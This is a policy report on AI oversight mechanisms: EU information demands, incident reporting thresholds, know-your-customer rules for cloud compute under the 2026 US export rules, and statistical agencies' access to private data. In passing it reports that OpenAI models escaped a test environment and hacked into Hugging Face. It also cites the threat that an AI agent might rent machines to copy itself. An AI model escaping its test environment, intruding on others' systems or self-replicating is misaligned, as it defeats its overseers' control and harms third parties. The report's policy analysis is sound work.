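Article 91 lets the European Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is following the Act, even if no incident has qualified for reporting. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

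By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

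A demand like this can cover details that a short incident form leaves out, such as who knew about the activity in May. But officials first have to know about the incident. In these cases they knew because Hugging Face noticed the intruder and the AI companies then published their findings. If the companies had kept quiet about a less visible incident, the Commission might have had no reason to ask.

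### How much companies should report

Reporting rules in other dangerous industries often cover near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adopts a definition for AI that also includes them, and draws on nine case studies of reporting in safety-critical industries. The Hugging Face break-in was more than a near miss because it harmed another company, but the American laws would still exclude it.

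A broader trigger would bring in more trivial reports. Arnold and Llerena propose to limit the burden by requiring only a brief notice at first, with a fuller account once the company has dealt with the problem or if officials ask. Companies could combine less urgent events in periodic reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that large developers must already send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a company has to report only the assessments it makes, it can reduce its duties by making fewer or less thorough ones, so the rules would also need to set a minimum standard for these assessments.

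Political support for wider reporting has grown since the summer. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed an earlier and stricter California bill, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November, a state report recommended expanding incident reporting and giving California the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). These proposals are not yet law, so the four descriptions still apply.

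Agencies also need staff to read the reports. New York's office made its first full-time hire only in September, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, identifies how incident information is sorted as one of the choices that will shape how California manages risk. States could divide the work if they shared the reports they received. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a secure platform that financial regulators already have. But Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict such sharing, which could leave a warning about national security with an agency that can do little about it.

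The case for a low reporting threshold is strong when reports concern a developer's own models. Only a few companies would have to file, most reports need not include users' conversations, and an unnecessary report would take some staff time. By contrast, a mistaken report about a user can send the police to an innocent person's home.

Suppose a company reviews 1,000 accounts whose owners have written about violence, and five of those people will attack somebody. Under strict criteria, the company refers 50 accounts to the police, including two of the attackers. Under looser criteria, it refers 300, including four. The looser criteria therefore add 124 mistaken referrals for each additional attacker, which is worse than the overall rate of one attacker in 75 referrals suggests. The additional mistakes might be acceptable if the police respond with a phone call or a visit from a mental health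 worker, but they would be much harder to defend if the police sent armed officers.

Looser criteria may also change what people write. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to calm users in distress and direct them to local help, which works only if they describe what they are thinking. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts may say nothing if they expect the company to call the police. Someone planning an attack can move to an open-weight model on a private computer, where no company reviews the conversation. It is unclear how many people would do either, but both would make the company's logs less useful for finding dangerous users.

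British Columbia's lawsuit followed a case in which OpenAI's monitoring had found danger and the company did not report it. Another company might conclude that it should refer more accounts, or that monitoring less closely would be safer. A law could discourage weaker monitoring by setting a minimum standard and by protecting companies that make reasonable referrals in good faith.

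## Know-your-customer rules for companies that rent out computing power

American banks have long had to find out who their customers are, watch how they use their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. In 2026, the US government applied parts of these "know-your-customer" (KYC) rules to cloud computing. The rules address a weakness in cloud providers' records, which show exactly how many chips an account rents but may list a false name for the customer.

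### What banks have to do

Egan and Heim (2023) model the scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* on American banking. When a company opens an account, the bank does five things.

1. The bank identifies the company, for instance from its registration documents.
2. It looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US Treasury's definition covers anyone who owns at least 25% of it or has substantial control over it.
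3. It assesses the risk. An importer that trades with a country under sanctions would face closer checks than a local bakery.
4. It monitors the account for activity that doesn't fit the customer, such as a bakery that suddenly receives $3 million from abroad.
5. If the activity looks suspicious, it reports the customer to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the Treasury that enforces these rules.

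The second step is often the hardest. If five partners each own 20% of a company, none of them reaches the 25% threshold, and the bank has to work out who controls the company. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer has an indirect share of 24%, which is also just below the threshold.

Egan and Heim report that regulators did not enforce the law's reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split larger sums between days or accounts. Congress later made this practice, known as structuring, a crime in itself.

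Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate is from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools. FinCEN's 2024 budget was $229 million, including money for 350 staff. On these figures, American firms spend about $178 on compliance for every dollar the government spends on FinCEN, so almost none of the cost of a KYC rule appears in a public budget.

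Spending is also a poor measure of how many criminals the reports help to catch, because banks have a reason to report too much. If a report costs a bank $100 to write, and missing a real criminal would cost it $500,000, the cheapest policy is to report every customer with more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a criminal (100 ÷ 500,000). With a penalty of $5 million, the threshold would fall to 1 in 50,000. Heavy penalties can therefore end the underreporting of the 1970s but leave investigators with too many useless reports to sort through.

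Compute providers would have less experience to draw on than banks. Egan and Heim point out that the AI sector has no established institutions for policing access to cloud computing, while financial investigators have spent decades learning what money laundering looks like.

### Egan and Heim's scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to check only customers who use a very large number of computing operations in total. They suggested starting at the level needed to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations, so they could apply the threshold without seeing a customer's code or data.

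A customer's total computing use grows as the work proceeds, so the provider would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. It would finish its checks before the customer reached 100%, or else cut off access. In practice, the provider would often know on the first day whether a customer would cross the threshold, because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to request them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim also expected most customers to be far below or far above the threshold.

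A threshold on a customer's total computing use is stricter than the same threshold on a single training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times as many operations as the final run, because developers experiment first. A company whose final run used 4 × 10^25 operations might have rented enough computing for 1.6 × 10^26, which would cross a threshold of 10^26 only if the threshold applied to total use.

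Above the threshold, the provider would collect the company's registration and tax numbers and the names of its directors. For each beneficial owner, it would record the date of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. It would check these details against public registers, and ask in general terms what the computing was for and whether the customer planned to rent it to others. Most companies would have the documents ready because their banks already require them.

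The provider would then watch for changes, such as a customer that had promised to run finished models but whose machines seemed to be training one. It would keep records of the customers it accepted, and also of those it refused, because a company that one provider turns away may try another.

Providers would report to the government only customers who fit a "high-risk" profile that the government defines. Signs of high risk might include being on a sanctions list, having strong ties to a country of concern, using money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than the leading models need. With a defined profile, providers would have to guess less than banks do about whom to report, so they would have less reason to report everybody. However, evaders who knew the signs could arrange their affairs to avoid them.

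Officials could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer who broke the rules. Egan and Heim also wanted substantial penalties and, as in banking, rewards for employees who reported violations. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme.

One reason given for the checks is that an AI agent might try to rent machines to copy itself. A provider that verified every large customer as a legal entity would be harder to fool. Such an attempt has seemed less remote since OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026.

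Egan and Heim's proposal was mainly about developing new models. It largely left out the computing used for deployment, though they thought governments might want to oversee that later.

### American rules before November 2026

For years, US export controls applied to selling chips but not to renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that needed a licence to buy a restricted chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country without a licence.

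A separate effort to identify cloud customers grew out of concern about cyberattacks. A 2021 executive order by President Trump told the Commerce Department to require American providers of infrastructure as a service (raw computing capacity on which customers run their own software) to verify and record who opened accounts. The department proposed a rule in January 2024. Its 2026 rules on remote users are based on export law instead and are much narrower than the 2021 order, which covered customers of every size.

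The first of these took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows officials to consider exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips case by case. The bureau previously presumed it would refuse them. The exporter must certify that the company receiving the chips will use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep out unauthorised remote users. The application must describe these procedures and confirm that the site will limit the computing it rents out for training or running models.

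The exporter must also list the remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. For a data centre in China, the list could include nearly all its large customers. The American government thus sees a foreign company's customer list before the chips leave the country.

The list has limits as evidence. It describes the customers expected at the time of the application, and it may be out of date within months. Much of the information must come from the company that wants the chips, and American officials would have difficulty checking it inside China. The bureau promises to confirm the relevant parts of each certification routinely, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate.

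The same form also gives officials information about AI in the United States. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers for use in the United States, so the exporter has to report the domestic number. For each chip model in an application, officials therefore get a national count that no single cloud provider could supply.

The bureau expected this to add about 100 licence applications and 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 17 minutes per application, which may be enough to fill in a form but not to investigate a data centre's customers. As in banking, the official figure seems to leave out most of the cost to companies.

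### The rule on remote access

The second rule closes much of the gap that the 2009 opinion left. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it brings the rules on remote access closer to "existing controls on the physical shipment" of American technology. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment.

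The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world, and it covers companies that get access through an intermediary. Officials decide on applications case by case.

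Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from another law firm, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, for example, is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but its rating is the same for both:

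312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The rule therefore avoids one ambiguity in compute accounting, where the same bill could yield two totals. The number of chips at the threshold is 12,000,000 divided by the chip's rating.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers | 16,000 | 750 |
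| The most powerful chip eligible for case-by-case review under the January rule | Just under 21,000 | 572 |

The H200 falls below the 21,000 limit, so a customer would need at least 572 of them. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, a site that size in the European Union would also have to report to the EU's energy database. European officials therefore already have a list of most EU sites that could cross the American threshold, but not a list of those sites' customers.

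For training, 750 chips is a modest number, but for deployment it is a lot. At 40% utilisation, the chips in the middle row would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the old American reporting threshold for a single training run. The same chips could process at most about 130 billion tokens a day with a model of 100 billion parameters, enough to summarise 65 million hospital notes. The bureau says it is concerned about both training and running advanced models.

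TPP measures speed, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold measures total operations. A customer that rented 5,000 of these chips for one day would be well above the bureau's threshold but would perform only about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. A customer that kept 700 chips for many years would never cross the bureau's threshold, but its total would keep growing. A speed threshold is easier to administer because the provider can read the speed from the order instead of keeping a running count of operations.

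### Whom a data centre has to identify

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on each customer. They must find out whether anyone in Macau or an embargoed country owns or controls it, even through other companies. For example, if a Singapore company with 1,000 chips belongs to a holding company in Dubai, which belongs to a company in Shenzhen, the ultimate parent is in China and the arrangement needs a licence.

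The answer is less obvious for a Singapore company that has no parent company in China but whose Chinese founders have moved to Singapore. The licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so the founders' nationality alone would not trigger it. The compute provider would still have to establish that the real headquarters had moved and that nobody in China controlled the company.

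A data centre also needs a licence if it starts providing computing above the threshold to such a company after the chips arrive. Sites that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or face "future export restrictions". In guidance from May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had said that legitimate data centre operators need not stop using chips they already had. Morrison Foerster think some of the new rule's claims about the legal status of such earlier arrangements are contestable.

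A data centre that checks its customers and finds none from the listed countries has no reason to apply for a licence, so officials may never learn the customers' names. When a licence is needed, the government learns about the customer from the application. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. American companies' sites in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which gives officials a partial record of the chips there.

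| | Egan and Heim's proposal | January 2026 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of concern | All who exceed the threshold | Remote users of chips exported to China or Macau | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country |
| Trigger | Total operations on the scale of training a leading model | An application to export the H200 or a similar or weaker chip | Access to more than 12,000,000 TPP |
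| Who makes the checks | Compute provider | Company that receives the chips | Data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories |
| What officials receive | Reports on high-risk customers | A list of remote users with ties to eight places | Licence applications, and reports on some shipments |

The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The customer's purpose therefore matters as well as its identity. A Chinese retailer could rent 5,000 chips to recommend shoes without a licence, but would need one to run a chatbot on the same machines. The data centre can't normally see which of these the retailer is doing. It could accept the retailer's word, or use software that classifies workloads from their physical traces. That software would have to distinguish recommendations from chatbot answers, which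 is a different problem from distinguishing training from other work.

### How customers could avoid the checks

A company can hide who owns it by naming someone else as the owner on its documents. If the Shenzhen company in the earlier example paid a Dubai resident to pose as the owner, the provider might see only a Dubai business with a Dubai owner. FinCEN has struggled with such shell companies for years. Egan and Heim hoped that a planned American register of beneficial owners would help, but expected determined customers to keep trying to hide who owns them.

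They also saw an advantage over banking. Few companies need thousands of advanced chips, so officials could investigate suspicious customers one by one and make spot checks. Twenty investigators could examine 200 large customers in some depth, taking ten each, but could do little about millions of bank accounts. This advantage shrinks as the threshold falls, because many more companies can afford 750 chips than can afford to train a leading model.

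Resellers create a similar problem. A data centre in Malaysia might rent 2,000 chips to a company in Singapore, which then rents half of them to a customer in Shenzhen. The rule covers indirect access, so the data centre needs to ask the Singapore company about its customers. The Singapore company may refuse, since the data centre could use the answer to win those customers. If liability depended only on what a seller knew, sellers would benefit from not asking, which is one reason to require due diligence as well.

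Customers can also split their orders. The November rule partly addresses this by adding up access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rented the Shenzhen company 300 chips rated at 16,000 TPP at each of three sites, the company would have access to 4.8 million TPP per site. If the sites were linked, the total of 14.4 million would exceed the threshold.

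Rentals split among separate providers are harder to detect. The company could rent 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers, for a total of 44.8 million TPP, without exceeding the threshold at any of them. This arrangement would suit deployment better than training.

Egan and Heim suggested that providers compare their customer lists to find such cases. American competition law may restrict this, so they wanted the government to publish guidance or Congress to protect the practice. They were encouraged by an earlier statement from the competition authorities that companies could properly share information about cyber threats. But customer lists are more commercially sensitive than warnings about viruses, so the authorities might treat them differently.

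It also matters how the threshold applies to several customers at once. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rented 100 of the same chips at one site, none would come near the threshold of 12 million TPP, but together they would have 16 million. The bureau's summary refers to access for "an entity", which suggests a separate count for each company. Morrison Foerster refers to access for "companies", and advises the industry to comment on how the rule adds up computing. If the rule counts customers together, a data centre would have to find out who owns many small customers to know whether it needed a licence.

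### Privacy and the cost of compliance

Cloud customers often choose a provider partly because it promises not to look at their work. Egan and Heim say the checks they propose would need only identity documents and order details, such as the number of chips, the hours and how the chips are networked. Some privacy would still be at risk, because the provider would hold the home addresses and identity numbers of the owners of some of the world's most valuable companies, information that thieves and foreign governments would want.

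Checking what customers do with the machines conflicts with privacy more than checking who they are. Egan and Heim accept that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, and that some providers have deliberately made it impossible for themselves to see customers' data. They expected an industry backlash against rules that seriously reduced privacy. A KYC scheme that checks only identity can intrude less on privacy, but officials then have to trust what customers say about use.

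Compliance costs take up a larger share of revenue at smaller providers. Suppose a provider charges $2 an hour for each chip, rents out every chip all year and spends $500,000 a year on checks. With 1,000 chips, it would earn about $17.5 million and spend 2.9% of that on compliance. With 100,000 chips, the same spending would be 0.03% of revenue. The real gap would be smaller because larger providers would have more customers to check, but even a small firm needs somebody who understands export law.

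Egan and Heim answered this objection by setting the threshold high. In 2023 it would have affected only a few customers of a few companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and Microsoft had itself called for KYC rules. The November threshold is lower. It exempts a provider with fewer than about 570 H200s in total, but a provider with 1,000 has to know who its large customers are. Egan and Heim also considered a compromise in which every cloud account gets a light identity check and only the largest get a full investigation.

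### Customers who go elsewhere

If only one country imposes know-your-customer rules, customers may move to providers abroad. Egan and Heim worried that this would weaken American cloud companies and reduce what the US government could see. They wanted other countries to adopt similar rules, and they wanted an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that don't meet them.

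The November rule relies on control of the chips instead. A customer that leaves an American cloud company for a Malaysian one gains nothing if the Malaysian company's chips are also subject to American export law. The bureau threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. The approach works only as long as customers need American technology and officials can discover what happens in data centres they can't inspect.

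Early reports suggest the rule has affected the market. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that $12.58 billion in AI cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. That estimate covers only about two weeks, and delayed contracts may still go ahead once customers have licences. The firm also expects Chinese developers may train models at home and run them abroad.

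If so, some of the most closely watched companies would do their training where American officials have no access to the provider's records. Egan and Heim had warned against a complete ban on Chinese use of the cloud partly for this reason. A provider can see how much computing a remote customer uses and can shut off access at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip. The November rule stops short of a ban, since it has a threshold and allows licences. Still, a government that refuses most applications will learn less about the applicants' later use of AI than one that approves some on condition that the applicants report that use.

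### What a verified name leaves out

Officials can use know-your-customer checks to learn which companies rent large amounts of computing power, who owns them and when a new one appears. That would make several other data sources more useful. With a verified registration number, statisticians could add up a company's computing power across providers and assign it to an industry. An investigator would know which company to ask for its API logs.

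The government would not learn about most ordinary deployment this way. If the software company serves 300 hospitals, and each summarises 1,000 notes a day at 2,000 tokens a note, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.2 × 10^20 operations a day. Four of the chips in the earlier example could handle this if requests arrived evenly, and the company would take about 2,300 years to reach 10^26 operations. It would stay far below both thresholds even if all 300 hospitals came to depend on it.

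Lowering the threshold to four chips would bring in the software company, along with many game studios, universities and film companies. Officials would have a long list of names but still not know which of them served hospitals. Asking the hospitals would be a simpler way to answer questions about dependence.

A model host could apply identity checks to its API customers, who are one step closer to the people using AI. This would add little in the hospital example, because the host would verify the software company but still not know which doctor sent a request. Identity checks would be more useful for consumer accounts. If OpenAI had required an identity document for both of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT accounts, it might have connected them earlier.

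At $1 a person, verifying the identities of all 400 million people who used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025 would have cost $400 million, and OpenAI would have had to protect their documents or trust another company to do so. People with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as somebody asking about an abusive partner, might stop using the service.

A host could limit the checks to its largest customers, as the cloud rules do, but a single answer can be harmful, so the number of requests is a poor guide to danger. Requiring identification for access to particular abilities, such as help with finding security flaws in software, would make more sense. Legitimate security researchers would probably accept this, since they already identify themselves to clients. An attacker could still use a stolen identity document, and investigators who followed the log would then find the wrong person.

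## How statistical agencies obtain private data, and bills to extend this to AI

A labour ministry studying how AI affects office work needs totals for many customers, not the information about particular customers that identity checks provide. Statistical agencies already get such totals from banks, payroll companies and travel websites. Some companies volunteer the data, some sell it or negotiate terms, and some must supply it by law.

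In April 2026, two American senators proposed a voluntary scheme of this kind for AI companies. Older arrangements give some idea of how well it would work.

### Payroll and card data that companies volunteer

The payroll company ADP processes the pay of about a fifth of American private-sector workers. From at least 2018, it gave the Federal Reserve weekly data on employment and earnings that were only a week old, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) noted in a letter to the company.

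In August 2025, Fed governor Christopher Waller mentioned ADP's payroll data in a footnote to a speech. Axios' *The real trouble with the Fed's jobs data turmoil* (2025) confirms that ADP suspended the Fed's access, which the company did not explain at the time. GlobeSt's *Fed Loses Key Employment Data as ADP Ends Access* (2025) relays a report that ADP disliked Waller's explicit confirmation of the arrangement. But Fed chair Jerome Powell had acknowledged the arrangement in 2019, and ADP kept supplying the data for years afterwards. Axios suspects that ADP feared for its relations with the employers whose payroll records it shared.

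The Fed lost the data shortly before a government shutdown halted the official jobs figures. In late October ADP began publishing a weekly estimate, according to Financial Planning's *ADP rolls out weekly US payrolls after halting data to Fed*. This is less useful than what the Fed had, because it is a single national figure, two weeks old and averaged over four weeks. On 22 September 2026, for example, ADP (2026) reported that employers had added an average of 20,000 jobs a week in the four weeks to 5 September. If employment held steady for three weeks and then fell by 40,000 in the fourth, the published figure would show an average loss of only 10,000 a week.

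It is hard to know how much the detailed data helped. ADP Research's *Private canaries* describes a paper that found private data helped predict the official jobs figures and might have justified an earlier cut in interest rates in 2025. ADP has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Mary Daly (2026), president of the San Francisco Fed, reported a correlation of 0.98 between ADP's employment series and the official one, but cautioned that private data do not always help. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both series rose for most of the period and would correlate closely even if they often differed on whether employment had grown in the latest month.

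Canada's finance department made a similar arrangement during the pandemic. Hemmadi (2021), in *Ottawa adds credit- and debit-card data to economic monitoring amid pandemic*, reported that Visa and the debit card network Interac gave the department spending totals under non-disclosure agreements. Interac's data let officials follow debit card spending at fast food restaurants in Manitoba, while Visa's weekly reports gave only national growth rates for broad sectors. Officials hoped to ask Visa for dollar amounts and regional figures at a meeting in December 2020, but it was cancelled.

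Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also receives aggregated data from payment companies, and Stein and colleagues suggest collecting data on AI use the same way. Model hosts could supply monthly token totals. The host would decide how much detail to include, as with Visa, and could stop supplying the data, as with ADP.

### Purchases and negotiated agreements

A statistical agency can also buy data. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates gross domestic product, used card transactions from the payments company Fiserv to follow consumer spending during the pandemic. Card data can arrive within days, and a paid supplier has a reason to keep sending them. However, the agency needs funding for the data every year, and the data leave out cash and anything else the seller doesn't process.

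Statistical agencies might be able to buy AI spending data like Ramp's, since Ramp already turns its customers' payments into statistics. Buying data from API logs is less promising, because selling even anonymous figures about customers' requests could damage trust in the host enough to outweigh the agency's payment.

In 2020 Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, signed agreements with Airbnb, Booking, Expedia and Tripadvisor for data on short stays in private homes, many of which official hotel surveys had missed. The platforms supply totals, such as the number of nights guests spent in an area, and Eurostat uses them to publish quarterly statistics. A 2024 EU law requires rental platforms to share data, starting in May 2026.

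A few companies also host most of the leading AI models, so a handful of agreements could cover a large share of use. If all of these companies joined, none would have to worry about being the only one to reveal its figures to the government. But the agreements would miss small hosts and private machines, just as Eurostat's agreements missed homes that owners rented out without a platform.

### Powers to compel companies

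Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017 allows the Office for National Statistics (ONS) to require businesses to supply specific data, which Stein and colleagues consider a useful framework for AI. In 2019 the ONS told Canada's privacy commissioner that it had never tried to compel companies to hand over personal information, and that it obtained aggregate data by agreement. New Zealand's statistical office reported the same. Companies may negotiate more willingly when they know the agency could compel them, although neither office offered evidence of this.

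The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, lets public bodies demand company data in cases of "exceptional need", most clearly in an emergency such as a flood. As adopted, the law also lets them demand data to produce official statistics, but only non-personal data, and only after trying other routes, including offering to pay the market price. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting the power to public emergencies.

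Requests based on exceptional need would suit a sudden failure at a major AI supplier better than a regular statistical series on AI use. A 2024 revision of the EU's statistics regulation looks more suitable for a regular series, since it lets Eurostat and national statistical offices request private data for European statistics in ordinary times.

### Statistics Canada's request for bank records

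Statistics Canada, the national statistical office, tried to compel the disclosure of private data on a large scale. It measured household spending mainly through a voluntary survey of about 17,500 households, which had to remember large purchases and record small ones in a diary for two weeks, and response rates were falling. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the agency warned members of parliament that poor data would have direct effects, because spending estimates feed into the price index that determines pension increases.

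In 2018 Statistics Canada planned to collect bank records, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Statistics Canada* (2019). Banks would supply every transaction made by 500,000 households over a year, including its date, amount, description and payee, and the account balance afterwards. They would also supply each account holder's name, social insurance number, date of birth, phone number and address. The agency would choose another 500,000 households the next year.

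Statistics Canada wanted the names because a household may use several banks. If one partner pays the rent from an account at one bank and the other buys food with a card from another, neither bank can calculate what the household spends. The agency planned to match the accounts, store the identifying details separately and publish only totals. In its privacy assessment, it promised never to use the records to check an individual's credit, spending or income (Statistics Canada, 2018).

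Statistics Canada had been discussing the project with the Canadian Bankers Association since April. The Logic's *Statistics Canada asked banks in August to disclose the collection* reports that the agency asked the banks to tell their customers once the pilot began. In October the agency wrote to nine financial institutions, citing its legal power to "compel the disclosure" of records. The banks replied that they had thought the project was still exploratory. They objected that the new files would attract hackers and that customers would blame the banks for handing over their data.

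Journalists revealed the plan on 26 October, four days after the chief statistician signed the privacy assessment. Within about two weeks, more than 20,000 people had signed a petition against it, according to testimony in the Standing Senate Committee on Banking, Trade and Commerce's *Twenty-Ninth Report* (2018). The agency suspended the project before it received any bank records. The committee concluded that if the project resumed, the banks should at least remove personal identifiers first.

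#### What the commissioner found

The privacy commissioner examined the bank project together with a second one, in which the credit bureau TransUnion had already sent the agency 44 million records on about 24 million Canadians. The commissioner considered whether both projects were allowed under section 13 of the Statistics Act, which gives the agency access to records that an organisation maintains. TransUnion could supply the records from a single existing database, so the commissioner judged that transfer lawful. The banks kept the information in separate systems and would probably have had to compile new records, which the commissioner thought the law did not require. The commissioner made no formal finding on the bank project because the agency had not collected any data for it.

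A law that gave a statistical agency access only to existing records might let it demand a model host's log of requests, including any patients' notes in it. The agency might not be able to demand a table of tokens by industry, which is far less sensitive, because the host may not have compiled one. A law intended for AI statistics should therefore allow the agency to ask for newly compiled totals.

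Canada's privacy commissioner also asked whether the projects were necessary and proportionate, although Canadian law did not require them to be. The commissioner was concerned that the agency had never specified how accurate its statistics needed to be, so nobody could judge whether it needed so much data. The commissioner also found that the agency had not given enough weight to less intrusive methods, such as aggregated data or paid panels of volunteers. The commissioner's office compared collecting every bank transaction to "total state surveillance".

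Statistics Canada replied that 500,000 households were less than 3% of the total. The commissioner pointed out that the sample changed each year and would eventually include nearly everyone. At 3% a year this would take more than 33 years, which weakens the objection. But each sampled household would still lose its privacy for that year, however small the sample.

#### The redesign

The agency then redesigned the project. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Compliance Monitoring of Statistics Canada's Financial Transactions Project* (2021), the project would start with a test on 5,000 households and later expand to 130,000. The agency also cut the number of data fields from 32 to 16.

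A calculation shows how much accuracy the smaller samples would sacrifice. Suppose the agency wants to know what share of households pay for AI, and the true share is 3%, about what the Bank of America Institute found among its American customers. For a simple random sample of n households, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ n)

| Households in the sample | Margin for the whole country | Margin for a group that makes up 1% of households |
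|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | ±0.05 points | ±0.5 points |
| 130,000 | ±0.09 points | ±0.9 points |
| 5,000 | ±0.5 points | Too few households (50) for a useful estimate |

A sample of 5,000 households would probably be enough for a national figure. The original sample was useful only for studying small groups, such as single parents in one province, and the agency needed to explain why policy required that much detail.

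In 2021, the commissioner welcomed the changes but was still not satisfied. The agency still intended to collect a year of individual transactions and link them to its other records. It described its public goals only vaguely and did not explain what 13 of the 16 fields contained. The commissioner asked the agency to submit the plans again before the final phase.

Jean-Guy Prévost, a political scientist, wrote in Policy Options that the commissioner's preferred alternatives have a drawback, because the agency can't easily link data to other records if companies anonymise them at the source. Similarly, an agency could use totals from a model host to see that legal work was growing, but it would need linked records to see whether the lawyers who used AI most went on to earn more.

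### What made the arrangements last

| Arrangement | Data | Legal basis | Delay | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP and the Federal Reserve | Payroll data on a fifth of private-sector workers | Company's consent | One week | At least seven years of data | ADP could end it at will |
| Visa, Interac and Canada's finance department | Spending totals | Non-disclosure agreements | Days | Early view of the pandemic's effects | Visa gave less detail than officials wanted |
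| Fiserv and the Bureau of Economic Analysis | Card transactions | Purchase | Days | Estimates of spending during the pandemic | No cash; needs continued funding |
| Eurostat and four rental platforms | Nights and guests by area | Agreements | Months | Statistics on stays that surveys missed | No data on rentals outside the platforms |
| Statistics Canada and nine banks | Every transaction of 500,000 households | Disputed reading of the Statistics Act | Monthly supply planned | No data | Public opposition |

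The companies that supplied totals had little trouble with their customers. According to a Portuguese study cited by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, using "somewhat aggregated data" was the key to getting card data in Portugal. In Canada, the finance department requested card totals and got them, less than two years after the statistical office had demanded individual records and failed to get them. The comparison is rough, and the pandemic probably also made companies more helpful, so the type of data may not entirely explain the difference.

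Openness seems to matter mainly at the start. Canadians learned of the bank project from the news, after Statistics Canada had written to the banks. The agency now publishes its mandatory requests for data, stating the reason for each and what kinds of personal information, if any, it covers. Statistics Canada's *Economic accounts* lists a 2025 request to the national housing agency for mortgage data grouped by postal area. A model host could point worried customers to a notice like that. ADP's clients had no such notice, so a governor's footnote could surprise them.

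An agency also needs protection against a supplier that stops sharing data. A contract requiring six months' notice would have given the Fed ADP's data through the shutdown, though ADP could still have left afterwards. A reserve legal power to require the data gives more protection, as does having several suppliers. If one of four AI companies left a scheme, statisticians could still follow the other three and estimate the gap, but the series would be of little use if the company that left had most of the market.

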